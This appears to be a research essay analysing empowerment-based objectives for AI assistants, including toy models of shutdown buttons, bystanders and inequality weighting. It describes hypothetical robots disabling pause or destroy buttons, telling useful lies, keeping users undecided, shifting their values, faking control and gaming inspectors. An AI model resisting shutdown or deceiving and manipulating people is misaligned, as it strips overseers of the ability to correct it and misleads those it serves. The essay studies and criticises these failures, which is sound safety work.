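Suppose the robot can decide in advance when to let her through the doors, the eight rooms are her only possible goals, and ζ = 2. Each step of waiting slightly reduces her power now, because goals that take longer to reach count for less. But once she enters a room, her power stays at 0 bits. With both her discount and the robot's at 0.99, the score is highest if she waits 81 steps. This wait reduces her power at the start from 2.97 bits to 0.65, but the robot still chooses it because her power rises as the opening gets closer.

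After 81 steps, the same calculation would favour waiting another 81, unless the robot had committed to opening the doors. A robot that discounted the future much more heavily, giving each step half the weight of the one before, would still make her wait eight steps.

The result about asking for confirmation doesn't rule out these delays, because it gives no weight to her future power. Some delay can be useful, as when countries let people cancel certain contracts within a few days, which protects them from hasty decisions. Many countries have such rules, but they set a fixed limit, while this robot would wait longer the more it valued her future power.

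Heitzig and Potham also expect their robot to protect people from themselves, although they have not analysed this formally. Giving someone the means to harm herself increases her power now, but she may lose much more power later if she uses them. So the robot would provide them only if it predicted that she would most probably not harm herself.

The formula has no separate term for harm, so the reasoning that seems sensible when the danger is an overdose also applies to anything else that leaves a person with few options. In the corridor, adding a ninth room as a possible goal would raise her power by only log₂(9/8), or about 0.17 bits. If that room had no way out, while the other rooms led to many more choices, the robot would have a reason to open it only for people unlikely to go in.

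### Will it let people switch it off?

The assistant is often one of a person's most useful options, so switching it off can reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham examine this in a toy model where a robot decides which of two buttons work. One button pauses the robot, which the person can undo, and the other destroys it permanently.

She has y bits of power from other sources while the robot is active and only x bits while it is paused or destroyed. A working pause button gives her 1 more bit, since she can choose whether the robot runs, and a working destroy button adds another. The robot assumes that on each step there is a fixed probability, p, that she will have it paused if she can, and another fixed probability that she will destroy it.

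They conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button. It will leave the pause button working unless she is too likely to press either button or would lose too much power without the robot's help. In their numerical example, y is 100, x is 90 and the discount is 0.99. The robot leaves the pause button working if p is below about one in 11 and the chance that she would destroy the robot is not negligible.

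The proof, however, doesn't use the objective that the paper defines. With the parameters used above, that objective assigns a penalty of 2^(−y) to a step on which she has y bits of power, whereas the proof uses 1/y. Losing 10 bits out of 100 then looks like a small change, when the objective treats it as a thousandfold increase in the penalty. With the objective as defined, the robot prefers a working pause button to having both buttons disabled when

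```
(1 − γ_r·p) · 2^(−(y+1)) + γ_r·p · 2^(−(x+1)) < 2^(−y),   so   p < 1 / (γ_r · (2^(y−x) − 1))
```

The table gives the highest per-step chance of a pause at which the robot would still allow the button, for y = 100 and a discount of 0.99.

| Power she loses while the robot is paused | Formula in the proof | Objective as defined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any chance | Any chance |
| 2 bits | 50% | 34% |
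| 5 bits | 19% | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 9.2% | 0.1% |

The correction makes little difference if the robot isn't very useful, but a large one if it is. When the robot's help is worth 10 bits, the robot would disable the pause button if she was likely to use it more than about once in 1,000 steps. Setting the parameters for less aversion to low power would bring the figures closer to the published ones.

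The destroy button has an even stricter limit because its effect is permanent. Even if the robot's help were worth only 1 bit and she never paused it, the robot would leave this button working only if the chance of her pressing it were below about one in 600 on each step.

In their conclusion, Heitzig and Potham say their results suggest the robot would "be corrigible", which they link to its tendency to ask for confirmation. They also say it might sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They aren't sure this is undesirable, because the robot would refuse only when doing so increased human power according to their measure.

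But a corrigible system lets its principal stop it, and this robot does so only when it calculates that it should. The calculation also assumes that the robot's help always increases the person's power. The most important reason to stop a robot is that it may be wrong about this. A robot that overestimated its usefulness would be more likely to disable the button, and the person would then be unable to correct the mistake.

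To keep people from becoming too dependent on the robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or even try to reduce human power. This assumption might also help here, because it would presumably give the robot more reason to leave both buttons working in case people need them later. The published model of the buttons doesn't include the assumption, so it is not clear how large the chance would have to be.

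## Does the objective reward changing or misleading the person?

An assistant can raise a person's measured power by opening a door, but her habits, beliefs and values may also affect the score. If they do, the assistant may score higher by changing her than by helping her. Whether it would do this in practice depends on what it can control and how it learns, and the experiments with empowerment-based assistants were not designed to test this.

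### Keeping her undecided

The coding method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* relies on the fact that effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of a person's own choices:

```
I(A; S′) ≤ H(A)
```

This limit also seems to reward indecision, although that is an inference from the formula and not an experimental result.

Suppose a person has two reliable doors and takes one of them 90% of the time. Her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits. If she were undecided and took each door half the time, it would be 1 bit. If she instead gained a third door and used it 5% of the time, reducing her use of her favourite to 85%, it would be only 0.75 bits. An assistant that could either open the third door or make her undecided would score higher by making her undecided, although only the third door would give her a new option.

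The assistant could keep her effective empowerment high without lying. It could take down the signs, remind her of the drawbacks of whichever room she was about to choose, or withhold information. Suppose she wants to play the piano and can't decide between two rooms, and the assistant knows that the piano in one is broken. If it told her, she would choose the other room every time, and her effective empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0.

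Some hesitation is useful, as when somebody learns about an option she had overlooked. But the measure rewards hesitation caused by confusion just as much.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has a lemma that ties a person's influence to her reward function. The lemma does not rule the problem out, because it fails for people who choose almost at random, and the objective would reward the assistant for getting her to choose that way. If the lemma always held, it would rule the problem out, because random choices reveal nothing about what she wants.

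Klyubin and colleagues' original measure doesn't reward indecision, because it doesn't depend on how the person actually chooses. Goal-attainment power falls if confusion makes her choose the wrong door more often.

One way to keep the assistant from teaching the person new habits is to train it with a person whose policy is fixed. Myers and colleagues did this in Overcooked with a cloned cook, but their theory lets the person adapt to the robot.

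A fixed policy means only that the same situation always produces the same probabilities, and the assistant can still change the situation. If the clone goes to room C 90% of the time when the signs are up and 50% of the time when they are down, the assistant gains by taking them down. The situation can also include what the assistant has already said. Heitzig and Potham take their behaviour model as given, but note that it covers how people adapt to the robot's past behaviour. A robot can therefore still use a fixed model of someone open to persuasion to work out how to persuade her.

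Training on finished text is a stronger remedy. The Empower coding assistant learns from existing programs, so nothing it does during training can affect the people or models that wrote them. This removes the incentive to change or mislead them from training, but the assistant also can't discover new ways to help by trying them. The incentive could return if developers later chose between versions of the assistant based on how empowered their users appeared.

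### An illusion of control

Salge and Polani followed the original definition of empowerment and measured a person's influence on what she senses. On this measure, a convincing illusion of control scores as high as real control. A person facing four locked doors has 0 bits of empowerment. If the robot leaves the doors locked and gives her a headset with four buttons that each show a different room, she has 2 bits, the same as if all four doors were open. A keypad and 1,000 simulated rooms would give her about 10 bits, still without any door being unlocked.

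The score is the same whether she knows that the rooms are simulated, in which case this may just be entertainment, or thinks they are real, in which case it is deception. Looking further ahead would help only if the illusion eventually broke down, for instance because simulated meals left her too weak to press the buttons.

Later methods measure the state of the world instead of what the person senses. But the headset picture is part of that state, and her buttons control it, so her control of it would still be worth 10 bits unless the designers left the display out of the assistant's description of the world.

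Goal-attainment power could handle this case better. If being in room C is on the list of goals and seeing a picture of room C is not, the illusion lowers her score, because she stops looking for the room once she thinks she is in it. The designers still have to make that distinction when they write the list. And if the objective ignores her senses altogether, the assistant could get credit for giving her influence that she would never notice.

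The assistant may also be able to raise its score by restricting its own observations. Myers and colleagues warn about such restrictions, and the formula for effective empowerment suggests one way they could go wrong. Suppose a person goes to room A every morning and room B every afternoon. An assistant that can see a clock predicts her perfectly, so her effective empowerment is zero. If it can't see the clock, both rooms look equally likely and her choice appears to carry 1 bit, so the assistant gains a bit by not looking at the clock, even though nothing has changed for her.

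Designers can prevent this by fixing what the assistant observes, which is easy with a ceiling camera but much harder with a robot that chooses where to look.

### Useful lies about other people

Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot they propose might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make those people less able to attain their goals. They expect this in coordination games and social dilemmas, where people who each follow their own interests can end up far from the outcome that would give them the most power overall.

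Suppose two neighbours fish in the same lake. Each will overfish unless she expects the other to retaliate, but there is only a 10% chance that either would. If they know this, the fish die out and each neighbour is left with 1 bit of power. If the robot convinces each of them that the other would probably retaliate, the fish survive and each has 3 bits.

With the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, the robot's penalty for each step is the sum of 2^(−power) over all the people:

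```
if they know the truth:      2⁻¹ + 2⁻¹ = 1
if they believe the robot:   2⁻³ + 2⁻³ = 0.25
```

The lie removes three quarters of the penalty, and nothing in the objective counts against it. Capability depends only on how likely people are to reach their goals and how soon, so it doesn't matter whether they reach them through true beliefs or false ones. The list of goals could include knowing the truth, but that would be one goal among many.

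As with the robot's refusal to be switched off, Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this behaviour is undesirable. The neighbours might be glad to have kept their fish. But they could also have agreed, with the robot's help, on a limit and a real penalty for breaking it. The objective would favour lying if that were quicker. The robot might also be wrong about how the neighbours would react to the truth, and they can't correct that mistake unless they know it has misled them.

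Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty based on the divergence between people's beliefs about how others behave and the robot's own model of that behaviour, but they don't specify the penalty's weight. The penalty would also give the robot a reason to share its model. They call the measure a Shannon divergence, probably meaning the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions agree and at most 1 bit. If each neighbour thinks retaliation is 90% likely but the probability is 10% in the robot's model, the divergence is 0.53 bits for each neighbour.

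With a weight of w, misleading both neighbours therefore incurs a penalty of 1.06w per step and gains 0.75, so the robot does better to leave them with the truth if w is above about 0.71. But suppose 100 other people also depend on the lake and would go from 1 bit to 3 bits in the same way. The gain rises to about 38, while the penalty stays the same because the robot still has to mislead only two people. The weight would now have to be above 36. No fixed weight can rule out lying, because the gain will exceed the penalty whenever a lie helps enough people.

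The penalty also covers only beliefs about how people behave. The robot could falsely tell both neighbours that the lake was polluted, which might save the fish just as well without incurring the penalty. The penalty compares people's beliefs with the robot's model instead of the truth, so if one neighbour understood the other better than the robot did, the robot would have a reason to talk her out of a correct belief.

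### Changing what she values

Ngo proposed defining power through the goals a person might have had. One commenter objected that a superintelligent AI could make people value only power. They would still be free to give power up, but the AI would never have to stop them because they would never want to.

In the corridor example, each of the eight doors locks behind the person once she goes through it, and the assistant receives a reward of 3 bits for every step she stays in the corridor. If the assistant can make her want to stay, it can keep her there without shutting the doors.

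Ngo's formula is less vulnerable to this than it may seem, because her actual goal doesn't affect the score. Making her love the corridor wouldn't raise the score, provided that the calculation really does replace her new goal with each of the others. But it wouldn't lower the score either, so the AI has no reason to avoid changing her values as a side effect. Some changes might even raise the score, since someone who had become ruthlessly single-minded would probably attain almost any goal more reliably. Ngo accepted that many concepts become fragile when an AI is superintelligent, but he thought that empowerment might remain robust for longer than corrigibility.

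The incentive is more direct if a robot weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it, as Heitzig and Potham suggest for a compromise with goal inference. Suppose she can always get into room A but manages to get into room C only half the time, and there is an 80% chance that she wants C. With ζ = 2, her weighted power is

```
log₂(0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.5²) = log₂ 0.4 ≈ −1.32 bits
```

If the robot persuades her to prefer A, so that there is now an 80% chance she wants it, the result is log₂ 0.85, or about −0.23 bits. This is an increase of more than a bit, though the robot has done nothing about the door to C. With equal weights, persuading her would have made no difference to the result.

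One remedy is to compare the person's values with those she would have had without the AI, as Harms's formula does. He suggests comparing them over only a moment, which would let the AI protect her from manipulation by others but would leave her open to gradual change.

Moving the queen from 50% to 90% in a single conversation reduced the AI's score by 31%. If the AI instead moves her by one percentage point a day for 40 days, and each day's comparison starts from the values she has that morning, the 40 reductions compound to only about 1%, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change.

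People sometimes want their values to change. Harms imagines wanting on Monday to feel like exercising on Tuesday, but not trusting an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thinks a corrigible AI should follow his instructions rather than act on the wish. This seems right, but comparing values doesn't explain why, because the comparison would count against the AI even if he had asked for the change.

Another commenter suggested allowing an AI as much influence over a person as people would ordinarily expect from the task. If someone asked it to teach her philosophy, it could change her mind about as much as a typical course would. Harms thought something like this might work, but he worried that a propagandist might offer resources to any AI that instilled certain values in its principal, and that the AI could use all of its permitted influence to do so.

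### The same problem with preferences

An assistant that works from preferences also has an incentive to change the person. If its score depends on how satisfied she is later, it can raise that score by making her want things that are easier to provide. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* mentions manipulation as one risk of training on human feedback and offers empowerment as an alternative, but effective empowerment can also reward changing people, though in a different direction.

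Suppose she always enters the room she wants. The assistant can satisfy her completely if she wants room A, for a score of 1, but only half satisfy her if she wants room C, for a score of 0.5.

| How often she wants C | Average satisfaction | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.47 bits |

If she begins in the first row, both assistants have a reason to weaken her preference for C. The one that maximizes satisfaction would keep weakening it until she nearly always wanted A, but the one that maximizes effective empowerment would stop when she couldn't decide.

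Assistance games in their original form avoid the problem by giving the person a fixed reward function that the robot can't alter. The robot can then increase its reward only by satisfying the preferences she already has. This resembles training with a fixed human policy and has a similar limitation, because real preferences change. A robot that works with someone for years has to update its estimate of what she wants, and it will have caused some of the changes itself.

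Developers commonly train language models with a preference model that predicts which replies people will like. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined whether this encourages replies that could disempower users, and found that users sometimes rated such interactions favourably. The researchers also generated 360 prompts meant to draw out disempowering replies and used another AI model to judge the results. Optimizing for an ordinary preference model did not reduce the rate of these replies or substantially increase it.

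This is stronger evidence that training on preferences may fail to prevent disempowering replies than that it strongly encourages them. Because the prompts were designed to elicit such replies, the result also doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that the preference model may sometimes favour a disempowering reply over a better one because people also favour such replies in the short term.

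The paper calls for preference models that include empowerment as a training signal. The signal's effect would depend on how developers measured empowerment. If they used effective empowerment, a reply that left someone unable to decide could score higher than one that helped them decide.

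## Can a model of what people can do be turned against them or against others?

An assistant that increases a person's empowerment has to estimate how its actions would change that empowerment. An operator can make the assistant work against the person just by putting a minus sign in front of the estimate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls this change "trivial" and warns that somebody could use the result to handicap political opponents.

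An operator can use the assistant to obstruct a person without knowing what she wants. With four open doors she has 2 bits of empowerment, and an assistant with the sign of its objective reversed would lock all four, which stops her whichever room she wants. If the operator knew that she wanted room C, he could lock only that door. A preference model would therefore save him effort, and it would matter more if he could lock only one door.

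Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built an opponent for a dungeon game in this way. The companion character that Salge and two colleagues had made earlier used the same kind of score with a plus sign before the player's empowerment. By default, the opponent picks the action with the highest expected value of

```
0.5 · (its own empowerment) − 0.5 · (the player's empowerment)
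    + 0.1 · (its influence on what the player senses)
```

The last term keeps the opponent close enough to interfere. The player wins by reaching a goal square, but the score doesn't refer to that square, and the opponent assumes the player is equally likely to take any action. The opponent looks only three steps ahead, which is too short for an injury to reduce what the player can do, so Guckelsberger and colleagues made wounded characters' actions fail more often. They report that when they changed the level or the characters' abilities, but not the score, the opponent found new ways to obstruct the player. This exploratory study of the opponent's behaviour did not measure how much harder the game became for real players.

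The damage a reversed assistant does depends on which measure it minimizes. Someone who always goes to room C already has an effective empowerment of zero, so an assistant that minimized effective empowerment would gain nothing by locking her door. Minimizing goal-attainment power, which scores how well a person could attain each of many possible goals, would be worse for her. Suppose she has one button for task A and another for task B, and presses the wrong one 10% of the time. If the robot always does the other button's task, she gets the task she wants only 10% of the time. Her power falls from 0.70 bits to log₂(0.1² + 0.1²), or about −5.6 bits, even though the robot doesn't know which task she wants.

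Access is the main limit on this kind of misuse. The operator has to observe the person or have a good model of her surroundings, and he has to control something she depends on. That would be hard for a politician to arrange against a rival, but it might not be hard for a landlord to arrange against a tenant, or an employer against an employee.

### People the assistant ignores

An assistant can also reduce someone's power without anybody intending it. Its objective can give each person's empowerment, E, a weight:

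```
objective = w₁ · E₁ + w₂ · E₂ + w₃ · E₃ + ...
```

The assistant's objective gives the principal's empowerment a positive weight, and would give an opponent's a negative one. A bystander, someone affected by an assistant that serves somebody else, has a weight of zero, so the assistant has no reason either to harm him or to avoid harming him.

Suppose a block traps the principal in part of a grid, and the assistant can push the block in either of two directions. Pushing it one way opens eight squares to her but jams it in a bystander's doorway. Pushing it the other way opens seven and leaves the bystander with the four squares he already had.

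| Where the block goes | Principal | Bystander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the bystander's doorway | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Into a side passage | 2.81 bits | 2 bits | 4.81 bits |

An assistant that maximizes the principal's empowerment blocks the doorway. She gains 0.19 bits from that choice, and the bystander loses 2.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which they revised in 2026, define the bystander's loss by comparing two assistants in the same environment with the same people:

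```
disempowerment = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)
```

J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, with later steps counting for less. The trained assistant disempowers him if J_B is lower with it than with the reference assistant. If the reference assistant were equally likely to push the block either way, the bystander would average 1 bit with it and 0 with the trained assistant, a difference of 1 bit on every step the block stayed in the doorway.

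They also prove a condition under which this must happen. A trade-off action is one that raises the principal's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if

```
η · δ_B > ε
```

Here η is how much more often the assistant takes trade-off actions than the reference assistant does, δ_B is the least the bystander loses from each one, and ε is the most he could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. If the assistant took five extra trade-off actions and the bystander lost at least 2 bits from each, he would need to gain at least 10 bits from the other differences to break even.

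The condition is only that losses outweigh gains. It leaves out the principal's benefit, which is the reason an assistant would choose such actions, so Yang and colleagues had to run experiments to find out which assistants choose them.

### Testing assistants with a bystander present

Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, puts a principal, a bystander and an assistant in a small grid with walls and boxes. The two simulated people take the shortest path to their goals, and each gets a new goal after reaching one. Yang and colleagues generated 100 five-by-five layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In every layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the principal's empowerment and another to help with her goal. They call the second objective goal inference, though their appendix indicates that this assistant observes the goal, so it may not have had to infer it. They compared both with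 an assistant that acted at random.

The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the principal's empowerment | Helps with the principal's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

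The differences between the objectives in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two could not. The contrast is greatest when the assistant can freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treats his movements as interference and stops them. The other assistant assumes that the bystander will move at random when it estimates the principal's empowerment, so its estimate already accounts for his movements. They did not test this explanation separately.

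Disempowerment doesn't rise steadily with capability either. Among the assistants that maximize empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help the principal without getting in the bystander's way. But the most capable goal-directed assistant did by far the most harm, so extra capability is safe only with some objectives.

In the revised comparison, the assistant that helped with the principal's goal had the higher rate in all four rows. These results are more favourable to empowerment than the paper's original title, *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), suggested. The first version presented the problem as a weakness of objectives that leave out people's goals.

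The empowerment-based assistant caused one kind of harm that the goal-directed assistant avoided. In one of the worst layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. The assistant wasn't working towards a particular goal for the principal, so it had no reason to move on.

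In another of the worst layouts, the bystander started in a corner, shut in by a box, and the assistant left the box there even though it could have moved any box. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. It counts only because they compare the assistant with one that acts at random, which would sometimes move the box by accident. The bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant at all. Comparing the assistant with one that does nothing would distinguish taking away a person's options from failing to add to them.

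The rates also don't estimate how often this would happen in a home or a hospital. The program that generates the layouts starts the principal in a spot where boxes can trap her, and all three agents share at most 25 squares. The definition of disempowerment counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would disempower about half of them, and only the 96% rate is far above that.

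The empowerment estimate is rough too. It assumes everyone moves at random for three steps, except for the first action of the person whose empowerment it measures, and it records only where that person ends up. It therefore measures neither how people behave nor the most they could achieve.

### Including the bystander in the objective

The simplest remedy is to give the bystander a weight of one, so that the assistant maximizes the sum of both people's empowerment. In the block example, this assistant would choose the side passage. Yang and colleagues tried the remedy on 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that maximized only the principal's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

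Across the 106 layouts, this raised the bystander's reward for reaching goals but significantly reduced the principal's. Whether that is acceptable depends on the setting. A nurse might welcome a slower robot that stayed out of patients' way, but someone who bought an assistant to save time might not.

The sum of people's empowerment also doesn't depend on how it is divided among them. Suppose eleven people live in a building and each controls the lock on her own front door, which gives each of them 1 bit. If an assistant gives one resident, its principal, control of all eleven locks, she has 11 bits and her ten neighbours have none. The total is 11 bits in both cases, so the joint objective scores them equally.

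### Giving more weight to people with less power

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that counts a loss more heavily when the person has little left:

```
P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h),   summed over all people h
```

Each person adds a penalty of 2^(−ξ · I_h), where I_h is that person's goal-attainment power and ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the person's power grows. The formula is derived from several conditions. Everybody must count alike, a person with unlimited power must add nothing to the result, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must be an improvement as long as it doesn't reverse their positions.

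If the figures for the building represent power in this sense, the penalties at ξ = 1 total 11 × ½ = 5.5 when everyone controls her own lock and slightly more than 10 when the principal controls them all. A robot using this rule would therefore prefer to leave the locks alone.

The rule also gives some protection to a person's last bit, such as her only remaining choice between two goals. Losing it raises her penalty from 2^(−ξ) to 1. If k other people start with 1 bit each, the most that any gain can do is remove their penalties, which total k · 2^(−ξ). No gain to them can therefore make up for her loss if

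```
k ≤ 2^ξ − 1
```

At ξ = 1, this protects her against gains to only one other person, so the robot could justify taking her last choice if doing so raised two others from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each. At ξ = 10, it would protect her against gains to 1,023 people, and at ξ = 33, against gains to everyone alive.

With such a high value, a tiny gain for one person can outweigh large losses for billions. Suppose one person has no power and seven billion others have 10 bits each. At ξ = 33, the robot would take 9 bits from each of the others to give the first person a tenth of a bit, because the total penalty would fall from 1 to about 0.92. So a designer can protect a person's last choice almost completely only by making the robot give almost no weight to what happens to people who have more.

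Heitzig and Potham accept that their conditions may look extreme and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. The comparison is a little generous, because a right normally forbids certain ways of treating a person, whereas this rule allows them if the gains are large enough. They expect the robot to divide resources equally in most cases, and to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. They have not tested the rule in simulations with several people. They also leave for later the question of how much one person can influence another's power, which is a large gap because much of the power people have in practice is power over one another.

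### Protecting bystanders means modelling them

An assistant can't protect a bystander's options without some model of those options. For joint empowerment, it needs to know which actions each bystander can take, and Yang and colleagues think this may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs much more information. Because one person's chance of attaining a goal depends on what everyone else does, it needs a goal-conditioned behaviour model of every person in its world, which in a hospital would include every patient and visitor.

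A robot that knows nothing about the patients may block a corridor they need, but one that can predict them well makes it easier for its operator to steer them. Unlike the principal, the patients never chose the robot and may not know that it is modelling them.

The simpler remedy is to use less information about people. The estimate in Disempower-Grid uses only the moves a bystander can make and where they lead, so an operator could use it to trap him but not to predict what he will do. It seems sensible to start with a model this limited, even though joint empowerment made no significant difference in nearly half the layouts.

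Whichever measure the designers use, they must also decide whom to include. An operator could make a robot disregard a group of people by leaving them out of the sum, without reversing any signs. The robot would then treat them as part of the surroundings.

### When the principal is the danger

If the principal intends harm, an assistant that increases her power makes her more dangerous. Because of this risk, Harms says in *0. CAST* that a superintelligent corrigible AI must only ever answer to wise representatives. Potham and Harms describe the aim as empowering "designated human principals", which leaves open who designates them. A corrigible AI could obey a landlord's order to take over every lock in the building and remain perfectly corrigible, since the landlord could still correct it or switch it off.

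One reader who reviewed Harms's proposal favourably still doubted it because he worried that corrigible AI would concentrate power too much. He thought training AI on a written constitution might lead to a better world if aligning AI turns out not to be very hard and several groups have powerful systems.

Leaving out the principal's goals makes this problem harder in one way. An assistant that inferred her goals might notice that she was trying to hurt somebody, although it would refuse to help only if its designers had given it a reason to. An assistant that maximizes her empowerment gives her the same options whatever she plans to do with them. Heitzig and Potham's robot should be more cautious because it counts her victims' power as well as hers. But because it never updates the weights on her goals, it may respond too little to signs that she means harm.

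A rule that protects bystanders also conflicts with corrigibility when the principal is the one threatening them. If she can remove the rule, it protects them only as long as she allows. But preventing her from removing it would also prevent her from correcting the designers' mistakes, such as setting ξ too high or leaving somebody out of the sum.

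## Which reasons for keeping human models out of AI still apply?

Much of Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models also depends on designers making mistakes. Their 2019 post gives four reasons for caution, one of which, the risk from bugs, covers three separate dangers. They were thinking mainly of systems that learn what people want or approve of, so any given reason may not apply to an assistant that models only what people can do.

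### Work that is made to pass inspection

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't certain it is safe, so they first run it on invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look sensible and are supported by arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the AI had no model of people, because it would know more about what makes a design good than about what makes one look good.

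Suppose half the designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the inspectors, they might also approve 10% of the bad ones. If it can predict them, it might get 80% of the bad ones approved. The chance that an approved design is good would then fall from 90% to 53%:

```
0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90
0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53
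```

Some of the problem remains even without a human model, because developers who reject a bad design will change the system and try again. If every version is bad and each has a 10% chance of fooling the inspectors, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions gets through. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this, since developers try far fewer designs than a search inside the system would. An AI with a model of the inspectors could test a million designs on it before showing one to anybody.

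In a reply to the post, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, agreed that losing independent checks adds to the risk, but thought it mattered far less than designing the AI well. He also argued that an AI whose work suits people must already have some information about what they want. That seems right for most tasks, but it is less true of transit, where travel time and reliability cover much of what matters, or of Du and colleagues' grid, where an inspector can count the squares a person can reach.

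### Mistakes that involve people's values

Kumar and Garrabrant think wrong behaviour is more dangerous when it depends on human preferences. Suppose designers try to give an AI a limited task but accidentally leave it maximizing something without limit. They would be better off if it maximized the number of puzzles solved than something close to human values, because with human values a sign error could make the AI pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

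OpenAI made a small mistake of this kind while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2, when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told its human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

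Shah was not persuaded by the catastrophic version of this story, in which designers give a powerful optimizer a formula they can never correct. The GPT-2 case doesn't settle whether that could happen, since the researchers could presumably fix the bug and start again. Another commenter doubted that an AI with almost correct values would be worse on balance than one with unrelated values, because the first might keep some compassion, while an AI that cared only about paperclips would have no scruples about threatening people.

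Manipulation is the second danger from bugs. A good psychological model helps an AI predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook, so Kumar and Garrabrant describe modelling people as very close to manipulating them, and Shah agreed. One commenter objected that a police data scientist could predict which crimes detectives will solve without being close to having a program for committing the perfect crime. But a criminal could use those predictions to choose the crimes least likely to be solved. The experiments on steering people's choices used simple predictors in much the same way.

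The remaining danger is that an outsider can coerce an AI that cares about a person's values by threatening something that person values. Shah replied that threats work only on an AI that shares your values, and that he would much rather have that AI than one that doesn't. An outsider could also coerce an assistant that cares only about a person's empowerment, by threatening to lock her in a room. If the designers of Heitzig and Potham's robot set its aversion to inequality very high, threatening to take away one person's last choice could work especially well, unless the robot had a policy of refusing such demands.

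### Models that are too much like people

Kumar and Garrabrant's last two reasons concern what might happen inside a very detailed model of a person. One is "mind crime", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating a computation that matters morally, such as one that can feel pain. An accurate enough model of a person might be such a computation. The other is that the model might contain unexpected agents, parts of the system that pursue their own goals, because a program searching for a good way to predict goal-directed people may find a method that is itself goal-directed.

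They thought human models raise the chance of unexpected agents only slightly, and Shah agreed that the problem is unlikely to matter. He thought mind crime was mainly a worry for people who expect AI alignment to fail, because if people stayed in control, they would probably stop it fairly quickly.

The table applies all six reasons to an assistant whose objective uses each kind of model.

| Reason | Capability model | Behaviour model | Goal-conditioned behaviour model |
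|---|---|---|---|
| Less independent checks | Mostly doesn't apply. It may include what an inspector can see, but not how she will judge it | Applies if it covers inspectors' decisions | Applies. It can predict what an inspector who wants a good design will approve, mistakes included |
| Wrongly encoded values | Applies. With the sign reversed, the assistant removes her options | Applies. With the sign reversed, it makes her powerless or completely predictable | Applies more strongly. With the sign reversed, it defeats every goal on the list |
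| Manipulation | Applies only if she relies on the system to learn her options | Applies, at least to particular actions | Applies, and the system can plan for each goal she might have |
| Threats | Applies. An outsider can threaten to confine her | Applies for the same reason | Applies. An outsider can threaten to put her goals out of reach |
| Mind crime | Doesn't apply to a list of moves and their effects | Very unlikely for a small predictor, harder to rule out for a detailed simulation | Somewhat more worrying, since a detailed version might simulate her failing at many goals |
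| Unexpected agents | Hardly applies, unless the system also plans on her behalf | Applies slightly | Applies most, since the model already produces goal-directed behaviour |

A sign error is less harmful in one respect when an assistant is meant to maximize a person's empowerment rather than her satisfaction. Empowerment can't fall below zero, and a person locked in a bare room already has none, so an assistant that minimizes empowerment gains nothing by also making her suffer. Killing her would also reduce her empowerment to zero. Goal-attainment power gives less protection, because if freedom from pain is one of the goals, an assistant that minimizes this power has a reason to put that goal out of reach too.

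The entry for unexpected agents in the last column depends partly on how the system is designed. A program that predicts how somebody would pursue a goal would itself pursue that goal if it were connected to a robot's motors.

### What an AI loses without a human model

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models is difficult. They don't know how to make good use of an AI that lacks them, and modelling people may be the best way to do many jobs. Even a set of abstract puzzles carries some information about whoever designed it.

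Shah pressed this point much harder. He measured the information an AI needs in bits, each of which halves the range of things it might do. A general preference for plans with little impact supplies only a few bits. A really useful AI needs many more, and Shah argued that an AI with that much information about what people want understands them well enough to model them.

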